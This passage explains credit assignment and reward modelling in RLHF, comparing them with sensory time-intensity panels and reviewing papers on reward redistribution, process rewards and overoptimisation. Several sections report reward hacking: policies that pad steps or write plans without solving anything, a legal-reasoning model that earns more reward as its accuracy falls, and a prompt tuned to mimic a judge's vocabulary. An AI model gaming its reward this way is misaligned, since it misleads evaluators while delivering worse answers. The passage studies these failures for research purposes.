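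The method depends on an accurate forecast. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that when they used PPO to train a model on long mathematical reasoning, the model's answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell. One cause was the common practice of starting the value network as a copy of a reward model. Reward models learn to score finished answers, so they tend to give low scores to unfinished ones, and the value network's estimates rise as the answer gets longer.

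For example, if the estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.8 in 60 equal steps and the final reward is 0.8, every word has an error of 0.01. The last word's credit is 0.01, but the first word's is about 0.19 because it also includes errors from later words. Training therefore favours early words over late ones, although no word was better than any other. Yuan and colleagues attribute the shorter answers to this bias.

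The second cause was the fading shown in the table, which kept the final reward from reaching the value estimates for early words. They fixed the first problem by training the value network on finished answers before reinforcement learning began. For the second, they set λ to 1 when training the value network but kept it at 0.95 for the policy. The model's score on a contest for strong school students rose from 5.6 to 49.0, and both changes were necessary for the full gain. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and Frans, 2026) improved the value estimates further by giving the value network information that the policy did not have, which made credit more accurate and learning faster.

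Zhang defines the correct credit for a word more directly, as the difference in expected final reward between the actual choice and an alternative, with everything before it held the same and the same policy finishing the task. A developer can approximate this for a chatbot by going back to the same point and generating many endings. An agent is harder to test, because text records may leave out important facts about its surroundings. Suppose an agent always presses whichever of two buttons matches a hidden coin, and always succeeds. If one button works every time and the other works only when it matches the coin, the records would be identical whichever button was the reliable one, and collecting more of them would not help. The developer would have to restore the original situation and try the other button.

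### Equal totals, different shapes

A developer can divide the final score among the words instead of estimating values. Here are three ways to spread a score of 1 over five words. The right-hand column shows each word's credit if the algorithm adds up the rewards from that word onwards, with no fading and no value estimates.

| Rewards | Credit |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 |
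| 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 |

The rewards in each row add up to 1. If every possible answer's rewards add up to its original score, dividing the score cannot change which answers earn most or which policy has the highest average return. This argument works only without discounting. If each word of waiting made a reward worth 5% less, the three rows would be worth about 0.81, 0.90 and 0.90, and a policy could gain from the way the score was divided.

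Learning speed can still differ. If the third word decided the score, the last row helps because it gives little credit to later words. Equal shares don't show which word mattered, but they bring some of the reward closer to the early words. In a 150-word answer, with λ at 0.95 and value estimates of zero, the first word gets a credit of about 0.0005 if the whole reward comes at the end and about 0.13 if every word has an equal share.

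Dividing the score can also make some mistakes harder to learn from. The algorithm credits each word with only the rewards from that word onwards, because a word normally cannot affect earlier rewards. But when a program divides the score after seeing the finished answer, a word can change the rewards given to earlier words. Suppose the last word turns a good answer into a bad one and changes the score from 1 to −1. With the whole reward at the end, the last word's credit changes by 2. With equal shares it changes by 0.4, and with the weights in the last row by only 0.2. The rest of the change goes to the rewards for earlier words, which may have been fine. So even if dividing the score leaves the best policy unchanged, training is not guaranteed to find it.

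A sensory panel would treat the three rows as three different products: one whose flavour arrives at the end, one that stays constant, and one that peaks in the middle. The panel would care least about their equal areas, which hide these differences just as the nearly equal peaks of the two lemonades hid the difference that consumers noticed. The shape is the panel's result, whereas a developer who divides a score uses the total to define what the policy should achieve and the shape only to help it learn. More ratings could show that a sensory curve was wrong, but developers mainly judge a division of the score by how well the policy learns from it.

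### Where the weights come from

Chan and colleagues took their weights from the reward model. Reward models are usually transformers, networks that use attention weights to combine information from different words. For each answer, the researchers took the attention weights that the model's last layer assigned to each word when it produced the score, scaled them to add up to 1, and multiplied them by the score. A score of 3 with weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 becomes rewards of 0.3, 0.3, 1.8, 0.3 and 0.3. This needs almost no extra computation, because the model has already calculated the weights.

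Attention weights cannot be negative, so a bad phrase in a good answer still earns a positive reward. In *SCAR*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead used Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a joint payoff fairly. They replace parts of an answer with blanks and measure how the score changes. A part's Shapley value is the average change in score from adding it, over all the orders in which the parts could be added.

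Suppose a reward model for positive film reviews gives "not bad" a score of 1, "bad" alone −2, and "not" alone 0. Adding "not" first leaves the score at 0, while adding it after "bad" raises the score by 3, so its Shapley value, the average of the two changes, is 1.5. Adding "bad" first lowers the score by 2, while adding it after "not" raises it by 1, so its Shapley value is −0.5. The two values add up to 1, the score of the whole phrase.

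Exact Shapley values for 20 phrases would require more than a million scores, so Cao and colleagues approximated them and usually treated phrases or sentences as single units. The method also assumes that a reward model can sensibly score text with parts missing, which is doubtful for a model trained on complete answers.

Both papers compared their methods with giving the whole reward at the end and with dividing it equally among the words. The scores come from the reward models. Chan and colleagues averaged them during training, while Cao and colleagues measured them on new prompts after training. The scales also differ, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

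| | All at the end | Equal shares | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues: film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| Cao and colleagues: film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Dialogue | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

The new methods scored highest every time, though Chan and colleagues' advantage on summaries was within the margin of error. Chan and colleagues found that equal shares did worse than a single final reward on film reviews and better on dialogue. Cao and colleagues found the reverse, even though they reused Chan and colleagues' code for both tasks. The benefit of spreading the reward evenly evidently depends on details of the training.

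The case for spreading the reward across the answer is most convincing when answers are long. When Chan and colleagues made the film reviews 140 to 160 tokens long, training with a single final reward often found a good policy and then lost it. Training remained stable with all the methods that spread the reward, including dividing it equally among the tokens.

A higher score from the reward model shows better optimisation but not necessarily better answers, so both papers also used other language models as judges. In dialogue, the judge preferred attention-based training to standard RLHF 69% of the time, and Shapley-based training to standard RLHF 56% of the time. For summaries, another judge preferred Shapley-based training 61% of the time. These differences are fairly large for a change only in how the reward was distributed, but none of the judges were human.

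#### Sentences first, then words

*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, July 2026) questions whether dividing a score more finely is always better. People judging an answer generally notice whether a claim is correct or a refusal is appropriate, and their verdict gives little information about single words. Splitting a noisy score among hundreds of words may therefore turn quirks of the reward model into training signals.

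The method divides the score in two stages. It first rewrites each sentence in several ways and measures how the score changes. From these changes, a bargaining formula calculates each sentence's share, and is meant to prevent one sentence from receiving nearly all of the score. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its words, and the rewards still add up to the original score.

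The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model with each method and had GPT-4o-mini compare the answers. The win rates against standard RLHF, Shapley values and the words-only version equal 100% minus the percentages of losses and ties.

| Two-stage method against | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 53.0% | 36.5% | 10.5% |
| Attention weights | 51.5% | 38.0% | 10.4% |
| Shapley values | 48.1% | 43.1% | 8.8% |
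| Sentence stage only | 54.5% | 35.4% | 10.1% |
| Word stage only | 48.6% | 41.6% | 9.8% |

The advantage over Shapley values was small, and it was even smaller (45.8% against 44.1%) when a separate reward model judged the answers. The results are also mixed on the paper's main argument. The word-only version came closer to the full method when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, but the sentence-only version came closer when the reward model was. The evidence on stability fits the argument better. Under more aggressive training settings, the word-only version was more likely to become unstable early, while the sentence-only version stayed comparatively steady.

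Visalli and colleagues' chocolate experiment also compared coarse and fine measurement, but its continuous clicks were new observations. Dividing one score among 200 words adds no new human judgements.

### Judging each step

Some training does use human judgements of the steps within an answer. A process reward model scores each step of a written solution, such as one line of a calculation. It learns from steps that people have labelled as correct, neutral or incorrect. PRM800K, a well-known set of such labels, covers mathematical reasoning. Labelling steps is the closest parallel in language-model training to discrete time-intensity, because the labeller judges at set points instead of once at the end.

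However, correctness can change abruptly from one line to the next, so the labels on either side of an unlabelled line are little help in guessing its label. A step can also be correct without helping to solve the problem, and Lambert notes that a label for correctness doesn't necessarily show whether a solution is on the right path.

Human labels for every step are expensive, so developers also generate labels automatically. A program can stop a solution at a given step, have a model finish it many times, and record how often the final answer is right. This measures how likely the model is to reach the right answer from that step, not whether the step is correct, so a step with a mistake might still get a good label if the model usually corrects it later.

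An outcome reward model, by contrast, needs only the final verdict. Developers copy "correct" or "incorrect" onto every word of an answer and train the model to predict that label at each word. This is step-holding in reverse, with one late judgement applied to all the time before it. The model's predictions can still vary within an answer, because the same opening can lead to a correct answer in one case and a wrong one in another.

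### When step scores reward the wrong thing

Process scores are new judgements, so they need not add up to the verdict on the whole answer. If training adds them up, it can change which answer scores highest. Suppose a process reward model gives 0.9 to a useful correct step, 0.6 to a harmless restatement and −1 to a mistake.

| Answer | Sum of step scores | Lowest step score | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
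| Three useful steps | 2.7 | 0.9 | Correct |
| The same, plus five restatements | 5.7 | 0.6 | Correct |
| Seven useful steps and one mistake | 5.3 | −1 | Wrong |

Adding the scores rewards padding more than solving the problem briefly, and even ranks the wrong answer above the short correct one. More accurate labels would not fix this, because every label in the example is reasonable.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, saw a similar failure in training. Their process reward model, trained on PRM800K, gave high scores to the policy's planning steps and lower scores to its solution attempts, which were sometimes wrong. When they summed the scores, the policy learned to write plans without solving anything, and training collapsed almost immediately.

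To fix this, the researchers valued an answer by its lowest-scoring step. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's score as its return, and later steps receive 0. If the mistake in the table is the fifth step, the first five steps get −1 and the last three get 0. Extra steps can no longer raise the total. In practice, the researchers used a formula that puts most of the weight on low scores, and they left the rest of the training code unchanged.

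With this rule, a policy trained only on process scores performed about as well as one trained on automatically checked answers, in about 30% as many training steps. The best version also used automatic checks on 10% of the problems. Trained from a 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 53.3% across five sets of mathematics problems.

The rule resembles the "peak" part of the peak-end rule, applied to mistakes. It is more reasonable for a proof than for a memory of cold water, because one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. But it would treat a policy that corrects its mistake much like one that doesn't. It also gives the policy no incentive to write more steps, since each one could lower the minimum. Cheng and colleagues found that some policies learned to answer in a single step or none, and they changed how they calculated the average return partly to prevent this.

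Other ways of combining scores favour solutions of different lengths. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, suggests rewarding each step with the logarithm of the probability that it is correct. This logarithm is negative for any probability below 1, so every uncertain step lowers the total. Three steps that are each 90% likely to be correct add up to −0.32, while ten steps at 95% add up to −0.51. Training would then favour the shorter solution, although each of its steps is less likely to be correct.

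A safer way to use intermediate judgements is to reward changes in the estimated chance of success. If the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.7, falls to 0.6 and ends at 1 when a check confirms the answer, the rewards are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4. They add up to 0.5, the final result minus the starting estimate. As long as every answer to a prompt has the same starting estimate and ends with the true verdict, padding an answer adds no reward and the best policy stays the same. Errors in the intermediate estimates can still slow learning.

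*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) recommends making credit for each step depend partly on whether the agent finally succeeds, so that the agent cannot gain reward just by taking steps that look useful. In the paper's experiments, learned rewards for whole steps worked better than rewards for single tokens, which may have added too much noise. In a box-pushing puzzle, the game's own penalties for each step helped little.

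Judging each step may no longer require a specially trained model or many human labels. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) cites a test in which process reward models, on problems unlike those in their training data, did worse than general language models given only instructions. The paper therefore uses a general decision model, without further training, to judge each of an agent's steps, and adds these judgements to the credit from the final result. An agent trained this way receives a series of judgements over time, but from a model rather than from people.

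## Where does the comparison with a learned reward model fail?

Like a time-intensity curve, a reward model turns a limited number of judgements into many values. The most serious difference is that training pushes the policy to raise the reward model's score, whereas people don't normally redesign a chewing gum to improve its curve.

### Predicting judgements of new answers

Interpolation fills a gap using ratings the same person gave the same product before and after it. A reward model has no such ratings for a new answer, so it has to predict the judgement from the answer's content.

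This difference sets a reward model apart from straight lines and splines, but less clearly from collaborative filtering, which draws partly on other viewers' ratings, or from PREFAB, which draws on the game. PREFAB's network is close to a reward model because it learns from earlier players' ratings and then scores recordings that nobody has rated.

A larger difference is how much extra data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, had a language model write 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. A large reward model stood in for people and chose the better answer in up to 300,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these choices and tested them on 128 new prompts. For each prompt, the small model selected the answer it scored highest from as many as 8,192, and the large model then scored that answer.

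The picks improved very slowly as the number of comparisons grew. In the researchers' theory, the greatest possible improvement over an average answer is

σ × √(2 × ln(1 + 2pM))

where σ is the standard deviation of answer quality, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Even if p were 1, increasing M from 1,000 to 1,000,000 would raise this limit only from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations. By contrast, halving the gaps between ratings divides the error bound for a straight line by four. These are different quantities, but the contrast has a clear cause. The theory treats the quality of each answer as independent of all the others, so a comparison gives information only about the two answers in it. A rating of sweetness also gives information about the seconds around it.

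Real answers resemble each other to some extent, yet the theory's formula fitted the experiments well. For the smallest reward models, it accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the best scores. A plain logarithm did almost as well (99.0%), so the exact form is uncertain. Growth in proportion to the number of comparisons fitted much worse (57%).

### Scores without a zero

Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, and the problem goes further than one unknown constant, because every prompt can have its own. Let r(x, A) and r(x, B) be the scores of two answers to prompt x, and add any number c(x) to both. Then

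(r(x, A) + c(x)) − (r(x, B) + c(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The predicted choice depends only on this difference, so it stays the same. If labellers only compare answers to the same prompt, no number of votes can determine c(x). Economists call this an identification problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) defines identification as whether data can distinguish the true model from others that fit equally well.

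Suppose a reward model scores two answers about nerves before a presentation 1.5 and 0.5, and two answers to a tax question 4 and 3. It predicts a 73% preference for the first answer in each pair. Subtracting 3 from both tax scores would fit the votes just as well, so the higher scores are not evidence that the tax answers are better. Mao and colleagues' tea panel could compare products by their scores because it had reference solutions.

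The duration of a time-intensity curve and the area under it depend on where zero is. Adding 1 point to every value of a 60-second curve, for example, adds 60 to its area but doesn't change the time to peak or the difference between two peaks. A reward signal with no fixed zero therefore has a meaningful peak time but no meaningful duration.

The missing zero does little harm to training itself. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

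(its probability under the starting model) × exp(score / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Adding c(x) to every score for a prompt multiplies all these values by exp(c(x)/λ), which cancels out when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. GRPO removes the constant more directly, by subtracting the average score of each group of answers. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes the same point about picking the best of several answers. A score that is always wrong by the same amount picks the same answer as a correct one.

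The constant matters when developers compare scores between prompts or between reward models, or use a cutoff such as rejecting every answer below 0. To compare reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy's answers averaged 0. That average serves as a kind of reference sample. Comparing an answer's score with it shows whether the answer is better than the starting policy's average answer, but not whether it is good enough to use.

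The size of the units can also be uncertain. If a labeller always picks the same answer from a pair, moving the two scores further apart always improves the formula's fit. Gao and colleagues' simulated labeller always picked the better answer, so they rescaled the learned scores afterwards to give realistic probabilities.

### Is there a judgement to recover?

A panellist who gave no rating at 150 seconds was still tasting something, so a value filled in for that moment can be right or wrong. It is less clear that a value for a single word in a chatbot's answer can be, because a reader probably has no separate opinion of "the", or of half a word. Live ratings could still record changes in a reader's opinion, such as when they notice a mistake in the third sentence or lose patience near the end.

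If so, methods that divide an answer's score among its words are not recovering lost ratings. Even the correct credit for a word, in Zhang's sense, measures the word's effect on the result rather than anyone's reaction to the word. This is an inference from how the tasks work. Asking people to rate text as they read would show how fine-grained their judgements are.

#### How stable is the overall verdict?

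People can at least judge a whole answer, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether that judgment always reflects a real preference. They examined two datasets with scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, they rated how harmful prompts were.

One PRISM participant saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms participant gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

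Most judgements were steadier than this. In PRISM, the same person's scores for near-identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). For PluriHarms prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 71% of paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart.

Ghafouri and colleagues offer several explanations. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and the greeting may be such a case. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot, and it depends on what they happen to notice. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Of 44 cases in which someone scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart, the researchers attributed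 25 to the lack of a real opinion and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. They judged this by reading the exchanges, so it is weaker evidence than the scores.

The Bradley-Terry formula allows for inconsistency. If someone picks one answer 75% of the time, it gives a score difference of about 1.1, which can be a sensible summary of a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for some preferences, but argue that the inconsistency does not average out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

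The limits of the scale may explain part of that pattern, since someone who rates almost every dangerous request near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. It is also unclear whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model.

Both datasets contain scores for single items, which may be less stable than choices between two answers. A person who feels more generous on Tuesday than on Monday might score both answers higher but still prefer the same one. Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable when one answer is clearly better.

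Instability does not sharply separate preferences from sensations either, since even a trained taster's curves for the same tea could differ a lot. But sensory panels repeat their tastings, so they can measure this instability, whereas most preference datasets contain few repeat ratings of the same answer by the same person. Repetition would still not reveal that one labeller takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, because both can be perfectly consistent. Sensory panels reduce this problem by using a shared vocabulary and reference samples.

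#### What if the rater's state affects the vote?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that working conditions could push many votes in the same direction. They hypothesize that people under prolonged strain, for instance from reading about violence and self-harm, come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. They have no direct evidence of this from people who compare chatbot answers. The evidence they cite comes mainly from content moderators, and it shows that the work causes strain, but not that the strain changes preferences.

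Even a small effect of strain on raters could grow. Suppose raters would normally split evenly between a comforting answer and a neutral one, but strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting one. If strained raters cast 20% of the votes, the comforting answer wins 53% of all votes. A reward model that fits this result scores the comforting answer 0.12 higher than the neutral one.

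Training can magnify that advantage. Under the formula for the ideal policy, the comforting answer's odds rise by a factor of exp(0.12/λ). If λ were 0.1, the factor would be about 3.3, and two answers that started out equally likely would end up with probabilities of 77% and 23%.

Collecting more votes under the same conditions would not remove the shift. The extra votes might also add less information than expected, because raters who share an employer and a workload may make similar errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, would provide as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured the real correlation. The researchers propose checking whether votes drift during a session or after raters have seen many distressing prompts.

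A vote can also depend on what the rater expects the system to do, whereas rating the sweetness of a drink requires no such prediction. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Someone who thinks the car drives perfectly may prefer the cliff road, while someone who expects mistakes may not. In the paper's human study, changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences.

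### When training searches for errors

A reward model's scores change the policy being trained, whereas a time-intensity curve has no effect on the gum it describes. Training therefore pushes the policy toward outputs that score high, including those that score high only because of errors in the reward model.

Random errors are enough to make the scores misleading. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 equally good answers, and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero. About one error in 740 is more than 3 standard deviations above zero, so 1,000 answers will probably include at least one. On average, the top answer's score will be about 3.2 standard deviations too high.

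| Number of answers | Average error in the top score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 standard deviations |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |

Picking the top answer does no harm here, since all the answers are equally good, but the score suggests an improvement that never happened. If the answers also differ in quality, some of the improvement is real. Gao and colleagues show that when quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the expected quality of an answer is

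average quality + (its score − average score) × V(quality) / (V(quality) + V(error))

where V is the variance. If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. The best-scoring of 1,000 answers would then score about 4.6 standard deviations of quality above average, but its expected quality would be only 2.3 above. Errors of this kind make the results disappointing, but a higher score still means a better answer on average.

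Sensory measurements have the same weakness. The peak of a noisy curve tends to be too high because it is the highest of many values. Likewise, a manufacturer who tested hundreds of recipes and kept the highest-rated one would probably overrate it.

A manufacturer could also end up exploiting a sensory panel's errors. Suppose it kept changing a drink to raise its sweetness ratings, and the panel had only a sweetness scale. Adding a fruity aroma might raise the ratings as effectively as adding sweetener, because panellists who have no scale for aroma may report it as sweetness (halo-dumping). The comparison with time-intensity therefore fails mainly because people use the numbers differently, since a panel's curve would also become unreliable if somebody optimised a product against it.

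### When a higher score means a worse answer

Quality can fall while the score rises only if the reward model's errors follow a pattern. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes a 2026 case in which a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A learned preference for length can do similar harm. Gao and colleagues point out that the policy can write answers longer than any in the training comparisons, past the point where more length helps.

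Many later studies followed the design of their 2022 experiments. Human votes were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised against the smaller models' scores, either by picking the best of n answers or by reinforcement learning.

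The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. To describe this, Gao and colleagues measured how far the optimised policy had moved from its starting point with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to answers. If d is its square root, then

gold score for best of n = d × (α − β × d)

gold score for reinforcement learning = d × (α − β × log d)

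Here α describes the early gains and β how strongly the errors reduce them. For best of n, the gold score peaks when d is α/(2β). The KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 2.4 for 1,000 answers and 3.2 for 60,000. The researchers chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Penalising drift did not raise the gold score the policy reached at a given distance from its starting point, so the penalty worked much like stopping early. The experiments left out any difference between what people vote for and what they want, because the gold model was correct by definition. Unstable preferences and strained raters could add errors that would not appear in these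 experiments.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a severe case in which a model trained for legal reasoning earned more training reward as its accuracy fell. Training changed its answers from right to wrong on 141 of 320 test examples and from wrong to right on 4, a net loss of 43 percentage points. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. The decline began early. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on a smaller test fell from 50% to 33%.

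The same failure can occur without any training. Wahi describes a production system whose developers revised its prompt to raise its scores from an AI judge. The share of its explanations that passed rose from 23% to 80% because the new prompt copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before.

### Fresh labels and uncertainty estimates

One remedy is to collect new judgements of the policy's current answers, then retrain the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of this, again with a large reward model in place of people. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero when the policy moved far from its starting point. By the fourth, it stayed positive at similar distances.

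Training each new reward model on the comparisons from every round worked best. Restarting from the original policy each time was also safer, because policies that had already exploited a reward model often failed to recover. The gains became small after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. All the models were small, so the number of useful rounds may differ for larger ones.

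New labels are expensive, so it helps to choose carefully which answers to compare. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) compare the answer that seems best with either another strong answer or the one whose chances against it are most uncertain. When they tested the method on minimising a mathematical function, giving equal weight to strength and uncertainty required the fewest comparisons.

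Developers can also limit how far the policy moves. Aouad and colleagues' theory suggests that the permitted KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A tighter limit wastes some of the information in those comparisons, and a looser one risks overoptimisation.

Another approach is to lower a score when the reward model is unsure of it. An ordinary reward model gives no warning that an answer is unlike anything in its training data. Many developers therefore train several reward models and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one formula covers several of the usual ways to combine them:

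adjusted reward = −τ × log(average of exp(−reward/τ))

The average is over the rewards the answer might deserve, and τ controls how cautious the adjusted reward is. Suppose one answer certainly deserves 0.8, while another is equally likely to deserve 0 or 2. The second has the higher average, 1, but with τ set to 1 its adjusted reward is only 0.57, which is lower than the first answer's 0.8. The adjusted reward is close to the ordinary average when τ is large and close to the worst case when τ is very small.

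Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimated uncertainty with a second network trained to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers to school mathematics problems. This network made larger errors on unusual answers, so they subtracted its error from the reward model's score. They also tried ignoring the score and picking the answer with the smallest error, which is roughly the most typical answer. The table shows the percentage of problems that a small language model got right.

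| How the program picked an answer | School maths: best result | From 512 answers | Varied reasoning: best result | From 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 79.3 | 71.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Score minus uncertainty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Most typical answer | 81.3 | 80.3 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

Subtracting the uncertainty prevented most of the decline in mathematics and some of it in the varied reasoning tasks, which were unlike the network's training data. But picking the most typical answer did almost as well in mathematics and much better in the other tasks. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from avoiding strange answers rather than better use of the reward model. Avoiding strange answers might work less well for creative writing, where the best answer can be unusual.

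Other recent results also favour uncertainty estimates. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives uncertain scores less influence during GRPO training and reports less exploitation of the reward model on three datasets. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared common ways to produce uncertainty estimates and found that their quality depended most on the size of the reward model and the model it started from.

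*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) attributes the uncertainty to answers unlike the training data and to inconsistent human judgements. Disagreement between reward models can help reveal both, but it is much less likely to reveal a bias that the raters share. If strained raters consistently favoured comforting answers, reward models trained on their votes would probably all overrate those answers and agree with each other. To detect such a bias, developers would need votes from people working under different conditions.
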